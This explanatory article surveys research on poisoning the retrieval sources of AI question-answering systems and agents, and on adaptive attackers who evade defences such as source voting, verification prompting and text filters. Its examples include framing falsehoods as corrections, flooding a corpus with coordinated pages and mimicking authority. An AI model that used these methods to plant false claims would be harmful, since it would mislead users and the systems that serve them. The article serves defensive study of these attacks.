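# How Adaptive Attackers Defeat Defences Against Poisoned Retrieval Sources

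## What is being defended, and what makes an attacker adaptive?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched at the time of the question as well as what it learned in training. Researchers at Facebook AI introduced RAG in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026). Language models' knowledge goes out of date, and they tend to produce plausible answers even when they lack the relevant information. RAG addresses both weaknesses. AI search engines use it, and so do many support bots and company assistants that read internal files.

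Anyone who can write into the documents a system retrieves can influence its answers without touching the model. Operators commonly defend against this by having the system compare several sources or verify what it reads. An attacker who knows about these defences can plan around them. How well such planning works has been partly measured, but is still partly guesswork.

### From question to answer

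Natural Questions, a public test set of search queries, includes a low-stakes question about how long NHL players stay on waivers. When a club in this North American ice hockey league wants to send a player down to a minor league, the other clubs usually get a fixed period in which to claim him. The correct answer is 24 hours, and researchers have tried to plant 48 hours as a wrong answer.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator assembles a corpus, the documents that the system can retrieve from. The corpus may be a private store or the open web. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question about waivers arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way, scores every passage by its similarity to the question and returns the k highest-scoring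 passages (the "top-k"), where k is often five. Many systems then re-order the candidates with a second, more precise model. Finally, the generator, which is the language model, receives the question and the k passages and writes an answer.

No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. Passages reach the model because they resemble the question, and whoever writes a passage can word it to resemble a chosen question.

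A poisoned document is one that somebody plants in the corpus to make the system give a false answer or take a wrong action. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions it must meet. It must be among the top-k documents retrieved for the question (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The paper tests the generation condition by checking whether the model gives that answer when it reads only the planted text.

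The comparison experiments test the two conditions, being retrieved and changing the answer, separately. On Natural Questions, strings of characters optimised only for retrieval filled 99% of the top-k places but changed the answers to only 1% of the questions. Plain false passages, not optimised for retrieval, filled 48% of the places and changed 69% of the answers. On HotpotQA, a test set whose questions require information from more than one document, the same plain passages filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A well-written false passage on the right topic can therefore sometimes succeed without any technical trick to get it retrieved.

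### PoisonedRAG and its 90%

*PoisonedRAG* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and much of the later work still uses it as a point of comparison. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three test sets and planted five texts per question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a set built from web searches. The attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the model.

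That result comes from older models such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. It also comes from an unusual setup in which the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model was usually reading almost nothing but poisoned text. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them poisoned, the attack's success rate fell to 41%, which is still remarkably high for such a small share of the text.

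*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later tested the original planted texts on an undefended system, using the full Natural Questions corpus, a different retriever and different models, and got 79%.

A system's exposure to poisoning depends a good deal on how its operator configures it. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 configurations on a curated set of 100 question pairs. A retriever that matches keywords let in more poison than one that matches meaning or one that follows links between documents. Of two generators, the one that declined to answer less often repeated the planted claim more often, by about 17 percentage points in the paper's regression. Having a second database lowered attack success by about 4 points, while copying the poison into that database raised it by about 6.

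Pereira and colleagues also found that increasing the number of retrieved passages from two to five made it more likely that a poisoned one was included, because each extra place gave the poison another chance to get in. This doesn't contradict the drop to 41% above, which came from going from five passages to 50. In that range, the attacker's supply of poisoned passages runs out, and every further passage dilutes them.

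### What attack success rate counts

All of these figures are attack success rates: the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Write Q₁ to Q_M for the questions, R₁ to R_M for the wrong answers the attacker wants, D for the clean corpus and G for the planted documents. Then

ASR = (1/M) × (the number of questions Qᵢ to which the system, retrieving from D and G together, answers Rᵢ).

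It is hard to decide when an answer counts as Rᵢ. Most papers check whether the attacker's phrase appears anywhere in the response. Zou and colleagues compared this check with their own reading of the answers, and the results were within about five points of each other for most models. The two methods don't agree in every setting, because a response such as "one source gives 48 hours, but this conflicts with the others" contains the phrase but rejects the claim.

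In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared how often answers contained the attacker's phrase with how often they endorsed it. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no defence, 60 of 100 answers contained the phrase, but a second language model acting as judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and could not classify nine. With the TrustRAG defence switched on, endorsements fell to 11, but the phrase count, which is the usual measure, stayed at 60 and so showed no benefit from the defence.

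The attack success rate also depends on which questions are counted. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a filter for retrieved passages, computes the rate over all questions, including those for which no poisoned document reached the top-k. This is a fair measure of overall risk, but a low rate may mean only that the planted text ranked badly, not that the model resisted it.

### False claims and planted instructions

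A planted document can also carry an instruction, such as a line that tells the model to ignore its task and do something else. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. It is a related problem with its own literature, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it separately from poisoning with false knowledge. The four strategies below concern only false claims.

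The distinction between injected instructions and false claims matters because instructions are easier to filter. An encyclopaedia article or a rulebook has little reason to address a language model, so a filter can look for text that does. A false claim such as "players stay on waivers for 48 hours" has exactly the same form as the true sentence. Mohanty and colleagues observe that such a passage is ordinary except that it is false, and that no surface statistic measures falsity.

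### The defences in outline

A source-diversity defence gives more weight to a claim when several different sources support it. For example, if four of five passages give the answer as 24 hours, the system answers 24 hours. Some versions, called isolate-then-aggregate, have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote among the answers. A verification defence makes the system check a claim, or mark it as unchecked, before relying on it.

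Other defences judge a document by its source. An allow-list restricts retrieval to publishers the operator has approved in advance. Provenance, meaning evidence of who published a document and how it reached the corpus, makes such a list harder to get around, because a cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a letterhead. But it doesn't show that the document is accurate. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on telling independent evidence from copies, lists among the limits of its own method that authentic provenance does not make the underlying evidence true. Reputation weights are less strict than an allow-list, because they keep every source and count each in proportion to its record.

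Text filters inspect the document itself for signs of manipulation. Simple ones do poorly. Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the corpus, but the attack's success rate did not change because a language model had written each planted text afresh. They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Machine-written falsehoods read smoothly, so the filter could not catch most of them without also discarding a large share of the clean corpus. Some more elaborate filters score well, but *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that they all share a difficulty, because a defence that uses only the surface of the text depends on material the attacker chose.

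The survey by Xu and colleagues includes 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that start by planting something in the knowledge base. Only 4 of its 56 defence papers describe defences that act primarily at that point, by controlling what gets in or by tracing bad answers back to stored documents.

### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Such an attacker may have only skimmed the documentation or may have a copy of the whole system. A claim that a defence "withstands adaptive attacks" therefore means little without details of what the attacker in the test knew, could publish and could observe.

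An attacker may know the question that people will ask, the retriever, the generator, the defence, or some combination of these, and some of this knowledge is more useful than the rest. In Zou and colleagues' tests with PaLM 2, full access to the retriever did not raise attack success, which stayed at 97% on Natural Questions and fell from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. Knowing the defence can help far more. Mohanty and colleagues built a system with three layers, one that screens documents on entry, one that re-ranks passages by trust, and one that takes a vote among models from three vendors. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, it cut attack success from 79% to 1%, which was a single question. They then simulated an attacker who had read the specification and noticed that the entry screen depended on one surface feature of those texts. Removing that feature got all 500 test documents past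 the screen, and the remaining layers did not make up for it. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

This attacker ran no optimisation and queried no model. Mohanty and colleagues call the attack adaptive but minimal, and they chose a minimal attack because any defence it defeats could be defeated by anyone who can read.

The scale of an attack depends on what the attacker can publish. Most studies let the attacker add a fixed number of documents to a corpus open to outside writers, such as a wiki or a web crawl, but forbid tampering with the retriever, the model or the defence. Five documents on one question take little work to produce, but thirty websites with plausible histories take much more, and several defences depend on attackers not making that effort.

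Attackers also differ in whether they get feedback. The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* gets none after inserting the texts. But a public search assistant will answer anyone, so an attacker can ask about waivers, see whether the answer has changed, revise the page and ask again. Xu and colleagues list attacks that learn from live responses like this. Many deployed systems will therefore face stronger attackers than a test that allows only one blind attempt.

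Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows the method, so that only the key has to remain secret. For RAG, this means assuming that the attacker has read the paper describing the defence and knows its thresholds and prompt. Xu and colleagues ask that defences be tested against an attacker who knows every detail not kept secret by design. They found that few defence papers report such a test, and they name only two notable exceptions.

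Adapting to a particular defence also has drawbacks for the attacker, and an adaptive attack is not necessarily stronger in general. In the *TriShieldRAG* experiment, the altered texts succeeded 56% of the time on an undefended system, compared with 79% for the originals. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that answers questions about building rules from a graph of linked facts. None of its adaptive attacks beat the ordinary one without the defence, and one of them could produce a poisoned text for only 32 of 72 targets.

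### Four strategies

The list of strategies used to organise this subject comes from *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026), a study of AI agents that consult public write-ups while doing security work. The attacker in the study publishes in advance and has no access to the running agent. The paper tested two defences: an instruction to separate checkable claims from uncheckable ones, and retrieval from several sources. Both helped when better evidence was available.

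They then named four things an attacker who knew about these defences might do next. The attacker could present a claim the system cannot check as one that has already been checked or can be (a disguised claim). The attacker could also publish many poisoned documents that support each other and appear to be independent (corpus flooding), make a document look as if it came from a trusted source (authority mimicry), or earn trust through honest contributions before planting a false one (gradual credibility building).

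Park and colleagues state that they did not test any of the four strategies. Their list is a single paragraph of informed conjecture, so any evidence for the individual strategies has to come from elsewhere. They conclude only that their two defences are "cost-raising", meaning that they make an attack more expensive, slower or less reliable, but not impossible. That seems the right conclusion to draw from an untested list, which gives reasons to doubt that the defences are complete but does not show how much more expensive an attack becomes.

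The list is also incomplete. The attacker who got past the entry screen in *TriShieldRAG* used none of the four strategies, because that screen was a text filter and the strategies mainly target defences that weigh sources or check claims. Attackers can also easily combine strategies. Thirty planted pages are more convincing if some of them look official. Each strategy breaks a different assumption, illustrated here with the waiver question.

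| Strategy | Defence it answers | Assumption it breaks | On the waiver question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised claim | Verification | The system can tell a claim it has checked from one that merely looks checked | A page gives 48 hours and cites a rule number that does not exist |
| Corpus flooding | Source diversity | Documents that agree come from people who found out separately | Thirty fan sites agree on 48 hours, and one person runs them all |
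| Authority mimicry | Allow-lists and reputation weights, where the system judges a source by its appearance | Only the trusted source produces text that looks like the trusted source's | A page copies the layout and tone of the league's rulebook |
| Gradual credibility building | Reputation weights, and allow-lists that admit sources on their record | A source that was right before will be right next time | A statistics blog is accurate for two seasons, then gives 48 hours |

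## Can the system check a retrieved claim for itself?

A system can test some of the claims it retrieves, but it can only believe or ignore the rest. Verification defences depend on the system distinguishing between these two kinds of claim, and an attacker disguises a claim so that the system will misclassify it. Park and colleagues make the most direct attempt to define the distinction in their study of security agents, which is also the source of the list of four strategies.

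### The Verification Boundary

A security agent is a language model that can run commands and read files. When someone asks it to find weaknesses in a piece of software, it retrieves write-ups by people who have attacked the same or similar software and uses them to plan. A planted write-up might falsely claim that a library blocks an attack that actually works. The agent can check this claim only against the files it can read and what the model learned in training.

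Park and colleagues call the files S and the model's knowledge K. For a claim c, verifiable(c, S) holds if the files contain enough to confirm or refute c, and assessable(c, K) holds if the model knows enough to judge reliably whether c is plausible. The level L of the claim is then

L(c; S, K) =

- code-verifiable, if verifiable(c, S);
- knowledge-verifiable, if not verifiable(c, S) but assessable(c, K);
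- runtime-dependent, otherwise.

The Verification Boundary separates claims that an agent can challenge using its files or the model's memory from claims that it has no means of challenging. Suppose a write-up states that a login page strips quotation marks out of passwords. If the agent has the page's source code, it can check. If it has no code but the page uses a well-known library, the model's memory of that library may be enough to challenge the claim. If the claim is about how an obscure version of a database behaves while running, the files and the model's memory may both be of no help.

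The same scheme applies to the question about hockey waivers. A system that holds the league's rulebook can compare a page that gives 48 hours with the rule itself. Without the rulebook, the model may still have learned 24 hours in training. But if the page says the league changed the rule last week, the model can't use its training to check the change, and the system needs the current rulebook to tell whether the page is right.

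L depends on S and K as well as c, so the same claim can have different levels for different systems. The claim about the database may become checkable if the agent has the database's source code or uses a model that knows more.

### What the agents did

Park and colleagues tested their agent on 11 capture-the-flag challenges, which are deliberately flawed programs that people break into for practice, and 11 real vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue. They wrote plausible but false write-ups for these targets, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agent searched a library of 8,651 security write-ups and ran on two generations of Anthropic's Claude (Opus 4 and Opus 4.6). They repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They counted a false claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something found only in the poisoned write-up.

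In some runs, the researchers gave the agent the poisoned write-up to see whether it would act on the claim after reading it. In others, they put the write-up into a copy of the library and left the agent to find it with its usual tools. They chose many of the challenges from a Korean training site because little is written about them in English, and where necessary they also withheld correct write-ups so that the agent would not find them alongside the poisoned one. They call this an information monopoly.

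Under an information monopoly, every model adopted every false claim in the comparison. GPT-5.3 and Gemini each adopted nine out of nine, and Claude, which ran on fewer of the challenges, adopted five out of five. The false claims changed the agents' plans as well as their explanations. Some agents gave up on a real vulnerability, some went after one that didn't exist, and some found the right flaw but followed faulty logic when they tried to exploit it.

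The results for real vulnerabilities, which the researchers tested on Opus 4.6, were more mixed. The agent rejected the false claims about three old, well-documented vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended. Seven of the eight false claims concerned behaviour that nobody could determine from the vulnerability's description, and the agent adopted all seven. It rejected the eighth, about the Redis database, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. An earlier generation of the model had adopted that claim.

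### How much the boundary predicts

These samples are too small to establish success rates of 100% and 0%. If each false claim had the same independent chance p of succeeding, seven successes in a row would have probability p⁷, which is still 5% when p is about 0.65. So seven out of seven is compatible with a true rate of around two-thirds. By the same reasoning, three failures out of three are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The difference between the old and the recent vulnerabilities is still probably real.

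A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues, as they state, assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly from the adoption they observed. The newer model rejected the Redis claim, for example, so the claim counts as knowledge-verifiable. Had the model adopted it, the claim would presumably have joined the runtime-dependent group, making the tally eight out of eight, so either result would have fitted the definition. The definition allows this because its only way to decide whether a model knows enough to assess a claim is to see whether it assesses the claim successfully. The boundary is useful for describing what happened, but it remains mostly untested as a prediction. A fair test would have people assign the levels before seeing any results, and then count how many claims the model adopts at each level.

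One challenge did not fit the classification. Its false claim was about how SQLite, a small database engine, handles its write-ahead log. The paper lists the claim as runtime-dependent, and all three model families adopted it in the cross-model comparison. But when the agent ran the same challenge with the full pipeline, it came across code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. Either the claim was checkable all along, or it became checkable once the agent could look through the code.

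The comparison between old and recent vulnerabilities, with its three rejections and seven adoptions, is mainly evidence about K and about how exposed an agent is on subjects newer than its training. The false claim about Log4Shell also concerned runtime behaviour, in this case a protection supposedly built into Java. The agent had no obvious way to test that claim from a description either, but its model had been trained on years of discussion of Log4Shell.

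### Asking the agent to sort its claims

Verification prompting tells the agent to sort claims into those it can confirm with the available material and those it can't before it acts on any of them. Park and colleagues tried it on five challenges where the agent had adopted the planted claims every time. With the instruction, adoption fell to zero in four and to about zero in the fifth. The agent marked the planted claims as unverified and went back to working from the source code.

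That is a large effect for a few lines of text. The instruction gave the agent no new evidence, which suggests that the agent could have detected the gap earlier but did not check for one.

But in all five challenges, an agent that stopped trusting the write-up could still read the program. The paper reports no test of the instruction on the seven recent vulnerabilities, where the agent had much less to read, and Park and colleagues expect it to help less there. Marking "this attack is blocked" as unverified doesn't establish whether the attack is blocked, so the instruction may only make the agent more careful.

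Five cases with no adoption are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%, by the calculation above. The paper counts only the poisoned claims and doesn't report how many true but uncheckable claims the instruction made the agent set aside. Such claims are common in fast-moving security work.

### What a disguised claim does to the sorting

Under verification prompting, the model decides which claims it can check while reading the attacker's text. If it marks a checkable claim as uncheckable, it loses some time or useful information. If it marks an uncheckable claim as checked, the agent will rely on the claim, and the instruction to rely on checked claims may make it more confident. A disguised claim is designed to cause this second mistake.

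Park and colleagues say the disguise might be, for example, a comment inside a code sample, invented patch notes, or a technical explanation that seems to refer to the agent's own files. All of these look like they belong in S.

The model should check whether verifiable(c, S) holds for a retrieved claim c, where S contains only material that the attacker didn't write. But the planted document d is in the same prompt as everything else, so the model may in effect check verifiable(c, S ∪ {d}), which nearly always holds because the attacker wrote d to support c.

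If a system checks whether the 48-hour claim has a source, it will find the made-up rule number on the page. But that citation is only another assertion by the same author. It becomes evidence when the system gets the rulebook from somewhere other than the page and reads the rule. The same applies to a remark that somebody tested the attack on the latest version, a table of measurements, or a quotation from an expert. Until the system verifies these independently, it is relying on the author's word that someone checked. One way to tell whether the system has done a real check is to ask whether the result could have been different. Looking for a citation on a planted page would succeed even if the claim were false, because the attacker put one there.

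In their pilot rounds, Park and colleagues noticed that the more successful write-ups tended to include invented measurements and a first-person story of solving the challenge, both of which are reports of a check. The researchers weren't trying to defeat the sorting instruction with them, so it is unknown how often a well-made disguise would get past it. Three other attack studies offer indirect evidence, but only one of them ran its attack against a system that tries to verify claims.

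### A falsehood presented as a correction

The first attack, CorruptRAG, needs a single planted text. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this text to present the true answer as out of date and the false answer as current. For the waiver question, the planted text would be a page describing 24 hours as the old rule.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of the three sets used for *PoisonedRAG*, with five passages retrieved per question and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. It succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, compared with 52% to 83% for a single text in the style of *PoisonedRAG*. All four models are now old. The questions also had little genuine evidence to retrieve: in a sample of 50 from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the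 top five.

A system that compares sources has trouble with a planted page that claims to correct the others, because the page already explains why they disagree with it. If four pages say 24 hours and a fifth says that 24 hours is the old figure, the system would expect to find those four pages even if the fifth were right. To settle the matter, it would have to find out whether the rule really changed, and when.

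Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on Natural Questions against two versions of the attack. Paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 91% for one version and from 95% to 90% for the other. Telling the model to disregard instructions inside the documents made almost no difference. A second model that screened the texts for attacks caught 10% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean ones, although it caught 95% of texts containing explicit commands.

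The fourth defence added more correct documents. It cut the success rate of a *PoisonedRAG* text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on about 80% of the questions. This result bears most on verification because the system had plenty of good evidence. However, none of the four defences made the system check the claim, so the experiment shows how a model behaves when it isn't asked to verify anything. It is an open question whether a sorting instruction would have caught the word "outdated" as an unsupported assertion, but it would be easy to test.

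### Fact-checking with real evidence on the table

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, attacked automated fact-checkers, which retrieve passages about a claim and return one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The researchers took 100 claims from each of four test sets, covering general knowledge (FEVER), science (SciFact), climate (Climate-FEVER) and health (HealthVer). They used only claims that the system had marked as supported or refuted before the attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it flipped that verdict to its opposite, so "not enough information" counted as a failure.

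The attacker could not query the target system, so it built a stand-in fact-checker, gave it genuine evidence from the web, and revised each planted passage until the stand-in returned the wrong verdict or the attempts ran out. With five passages retrieved and five planted per claim, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average across 11 models. In that setup, as in the one behind the headline figure for *PoisonedRAG*, planted passages could fill every retrieved slot. When five of ten retrieved passages were planted, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against open-source models, 67% against models trained to reason at length and 65% against commercial ones. With one planted passage among ten, GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on 21% to 48% of claims, depending on the test set.

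CorruptRAG did much worse under these conditions. Wu and colleagues reran it with one planted passage among ten, and it succeeded between 16% and 56% of the time across three models and the four test sets. The task, the claims and the scoring all differ from the original experiment, so the drop can't be attributed to any single change. Still, a fall from more than 84% against thin evidence to less than 60% against ample evidence broadly fits the idea of the boundary.

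One of their worked examples, which comes close to a disguised claim, aimed to get the fact-checker to accept that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. Flat denials failed. The attack succeeded by conceding that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital, emphasising the true fact that the government sits in The Hague, and presenting The Hague as the capital in practice. A system that checks the verifiable part will find it true, and may then accept the conclusion as well.

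Wu and colleagues also tested the attack against an agent that searches, reads what it finds, reflects and searches again before giving a verdict. With one planted passage per claim, the attack succeeded on 37% to 65% of claims, depending on the test set, and with five it succeeded on 88% to 94%. Against GPT-4o reading five passages once, the rates were 23% to 44% with one planted passage and 78% to 95% with five. The two set-ups weren't matched, so this doesn't prove that the extra steps did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. This seems to be because every new search went back to the same poisoned corpus, and the planted passages turned up at least 99% of the time. The agent also tended to settle on a definite verdict when the evidence conflicted. In the notation above, the extra searches added nothing to S that the attacker couldn't reach.

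Three further defences had the model combine the passages more carefully. The table gives the attack's success rate (%) against GPT-4o when five of the ten passages were planted.

| Test set | No defence | One vote per passage | One vote per group of similar passages | Model adds a passage from its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general) | 63 | 93 | 54 | 33 |
| HealthVer (health) | 59 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
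| SciFact (science) | 82 | 98 | 52 | 62 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 67 | 87 | 48 | 43 |

Giving each passage a vote made things worse. Many genuine passages probably don't settle the question on their own, whereas every planted one gives a clear verdict. The method in the last column is more relevant to the boundary. The model first writes down what it remembers, groups that passage and the retrieved ones by content, and picks the answer of the group it has most confidence in. This explicitly includes K in the comparison. The method cut the attack's success by 30 points on general knowledge but by only 12 on health, as expected if it relies on what the model already knows.

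A separate analysis by Wu and colleagues comes closest to an independent test of the boundary. Before any attack, they sorted FEVER claims by comparing the model's verdict from memory, its verdict with retrieved evidence and the true answer. The attack succeeded 52% of the time where all three agreed, 75% where memory and retrieval conflicted, and 98% where nothing settled the claim either way. Because the groups don't depend on attack results, the analysis avoids the circularity in the study of security agents, and the order matches what Park and colleagues would predict.

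They report that the agent adopted almost no claims it could refute from its files. The attack's 52% success rate fits that finding much less well, because here the model knew the answer and the retrieved evidence confirmed it. The kind of evidence may explain the difference. Source code shows what a program does, whatever a write-up says about it, while a fact-checker can only compare passages with other passages. Evidently, a model that can refute a claim won't always do so.

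The models' written explanations do little to reveal these failures. Wu and colleagues report that every flipped verdict came with a justification supporting it, but elsewhere they describe models that gave the false verdict while expressing doubts about the evidence. Experiments on a defence called CORDON-MAS likewise found that models can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim.

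All of these tests used only the text of each passage. A real fact-checker may also see who published a passage and when, and Wu and colleagues list this omission among the limits of their work.

### A planted chain of reasoning

Models trained to reason write out a series of steps before they answer, which might make them better at checking what they read. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single planted document that imitates such a series of steps. The document appears to weigh the evidence and arrive at the attacker's answer.

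The study used three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5) and 100 questions from each of three question sets, with five passages retrieved per question. The first version of the planted document succeeded on 21% to 47% of the questions. The attacker could then see the system's reasoning, its answer and the documents it had retrieved, and revise the planted document up to three times. After that, success rose to between 52% and 80%. This is a strong attacker, and an operator who hides the reasoning takes away much of the feedback that drives the revisions, though the study doesn't measure how much this would reduce the attack's success. A document tuned to one model usually worked less well on another.

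A comparison between two versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives more direct evidence on whether reasoning protects against poisoned sources. A planted command worked on 65% of questions with the ordinary version and on 32% with the version trained to reason. The success rate of a plain false passage fell from 58% to 51%, while that of the imitation of reasoning, with feedback, went from 72% to 74%. So reasoning seems to help a good deal against commands, a little against plain falsehoods and not at all against documents that imitate reasoning.

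Of the three attacks, this one most closely resembles a disguised claim, because it gives the model a finished check. But Song and colleagues tested no defence. They didn't tell the models to separate what they could confirm from what they couldn't, and it is quite possible that such an instruction would have exposed the chain of reasoning as unsupported.

### Bringing a claim within reach

An agent can investigate a retrieved claim by running the program, looking up which version is installed and reading that version's code, or opening the original record. Each of these adds something to S and can turn a runtime-dependent claim into one the agent can check.

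Park and colleagues accept that this could work, but none of their agents inspected an exact version or tested the disputed behaviour. The case for such checks therefore rests on argument and one encouraging example, the SQLite challenge.

The argument is a good one, though, because several of the claims were easier to check than "runtime-dependent" suggests. One challenge depended on whether glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, accepts internet addresses written in hexadecimal. An agent with a command line and the right version of the library could probably test that in under a minute. False claims succeeded for seven recent vulnerabilities, four of them in software with public source code (React, n8n, OpenSSL and Apache Tika). An agent could have fetched that code and looked for the protection that the write-up described. The other three, in Microsoft's SharePoint and WSUS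 and Oracle's E-Business Suite, are harder to check because the code is private and a test needs a working copy.

The check has to be independent of the document. If the agent runs a test script that came with the planted write-up, the attacker decides what the script prints. If it follows the page's link to the "official" record, it may reach another page the attacker wrote. The tested version also has to match the one on the server, because a test on this year's release is weak evidence about a server that still runs last year's.

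A system usually checks a claim about the world by consulting a record. This is easy for the waiver question, because a league publishes its rules and the current text gives the answer. Health claims are harder to check because a system can't run a clinical trial to answer a question. It has to read reports of trials that other people ran, and must again decide which reports to believe.

Some claims can't be checked whatever tools the system has, such as what two people said in private, how someone has configured a server the system has no access to, or what will happen next season. The system could test other claims only by doing damage, as with a claim that an attack would bring down a hospital's live network. Others can't be checked at first but can be later. In the first days after somebody discloses a vulnerability, there may be no patch, advisory or second account, and a planted write-up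 can be the only source on the subject until those appear.

For such claims, Park and colleagues recommend that the agent treat any plan that depends on them as provisional, and look for more evidence or hand the decision to a person. It could also refuse to answer. A system that must answer can judge the claim only by who is making it and how many others agree.

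## What is agreement between sources worth when one attacker can write many of them?

Suppose a system finds the claim that players stay on waivers for 48 hours on five pages, but can't check whether it is true. How much weight the pages deserve depends on how their writers came to make the same claim. We can calculate that weight with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false.

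Say the odds on 48 hours start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and that a page is three times likelier to give this figure if it is true. If five authors looked up the rule separately, their ratios multiply:

(1/9) × 3⁵ = 243/9 = 27.

The odds are now 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if four of the authors copied the fifth, their pages add no further evidence. The odds are then (1/9) × 3, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The five pages could read exactly the same whether or not the authors copied.

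Most agreement falls between these extremes, because honest writers read each other and use the same reference books. For numerical estimates such as forecasts, if the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ, then n equally good sources are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five sources are worth 2.8 independent ones and thirty are worth 4.4. However many sources there are, they are never worth more than five independent ones.

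### The ceiling on agreement

In corpus flooding, one attacker writes many of the pages that agree. Because this can happen, agreement between pages proves less, even when no one has flooded the corpus.

Let A be the event that all n sources the system reads state the claim. Let c be the probability that, if the claim is false, somebody runs a campaign that produces this agreement. Then P(A | false) is at least c, because the campaign alone makes A happen that often. P(A | true) can't exceed 1. So

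P(A | true) / P(A | false) ≤ 1/c.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of sources. If c is 0.05, agreement can multiply the odds by at most 20, so odds of 1 to 9 can rise to at most 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

The combined ratio approaches its limit quickly as sources are added. Suppose every honest source states the claim if it is true and a third do if it is false, which gives the same ratio of 3 per source. The combined ratio for n sources is then 1/(c + (1 − c)/3ⁿ).

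| Sources that agree | Likelihood ratio with no campaign possible | Likelihood ratio with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 20.0 |

Nobody knows c, and it must differ enormously between questions. Hardly anyone gains by lying about hockey waivers, so c might be one in 100,000 for those questions, which would make the ceiling too high to matter. c will be much higher for questions about which phone to buy or whether a bank is solvent. The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to c because attackers choose which questions to target.

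A defence can raise the ceiling by making successful campaigns rarer. If a check on the sources blocks nine campaigns in ten but no honest agreement, c drops from 0.05 to 0.005 and the ceiling rises from 20 to 200. If the attacker learns to pass the check, the ceiling falls back to 20.

### Taking a vote among separate answers

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented RobustRAG, which they describe as the first defence with certified robustness against poisoned retrieval. Certified robustness is a proof that an answer stays correct under any attack within a stated limit. For RobustRAG, the limit is k′ planted passages among the k that the system retrieves. The attacker may know the defence, the model and the question, write anything in those passages and place them at any rank.

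RobustRAG first divides the passages into separate groups, by default one passage per group. The model answers the question separately for each group, using only that group's passages, and may abstain. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only its own group's answer. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer groups to outvote the corrupted ones, and putting every passage in a single group is the same as ordinary RAG.

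RobustRAG's last step combines the answers. On multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. In free text, "24 hours" and "one day" would count as different votes, so one version extracts keywords instead. It counts each keyword once per answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest without showing it the passages. Another version works on one word fragment at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the separate groups give to each possible next fragment, so no group can add more than 1 to a fragment's total.

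The proof is easiest to follow for voting. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and one is planted, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage and leaves nine. Six of the nine give 24 hours, two give 48 hours and one gives no answer. The planted passage can at most bring the vote to six against three. In general, if k′ passages are planted and the leading answer among the remaining honest passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, that answer wins whatever the planted passages contain.

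Xiang and colleagues computed how often this kind of guarantee holds when one of ten passages is planted. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, the small model Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 71%, meaning that for 71% of the questions, no text in the planted passage could have produced a wrong answer. Its accuracy without an attack was 81%. For short free-text answers, certified accuracy was between 26% and 38% across two small models and two test sets.

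Real attacks usually fall short of the worst case. In tests on the free-text news questions using false passages in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, attack success with Mistral-7B fell from 80% to 11–15%.

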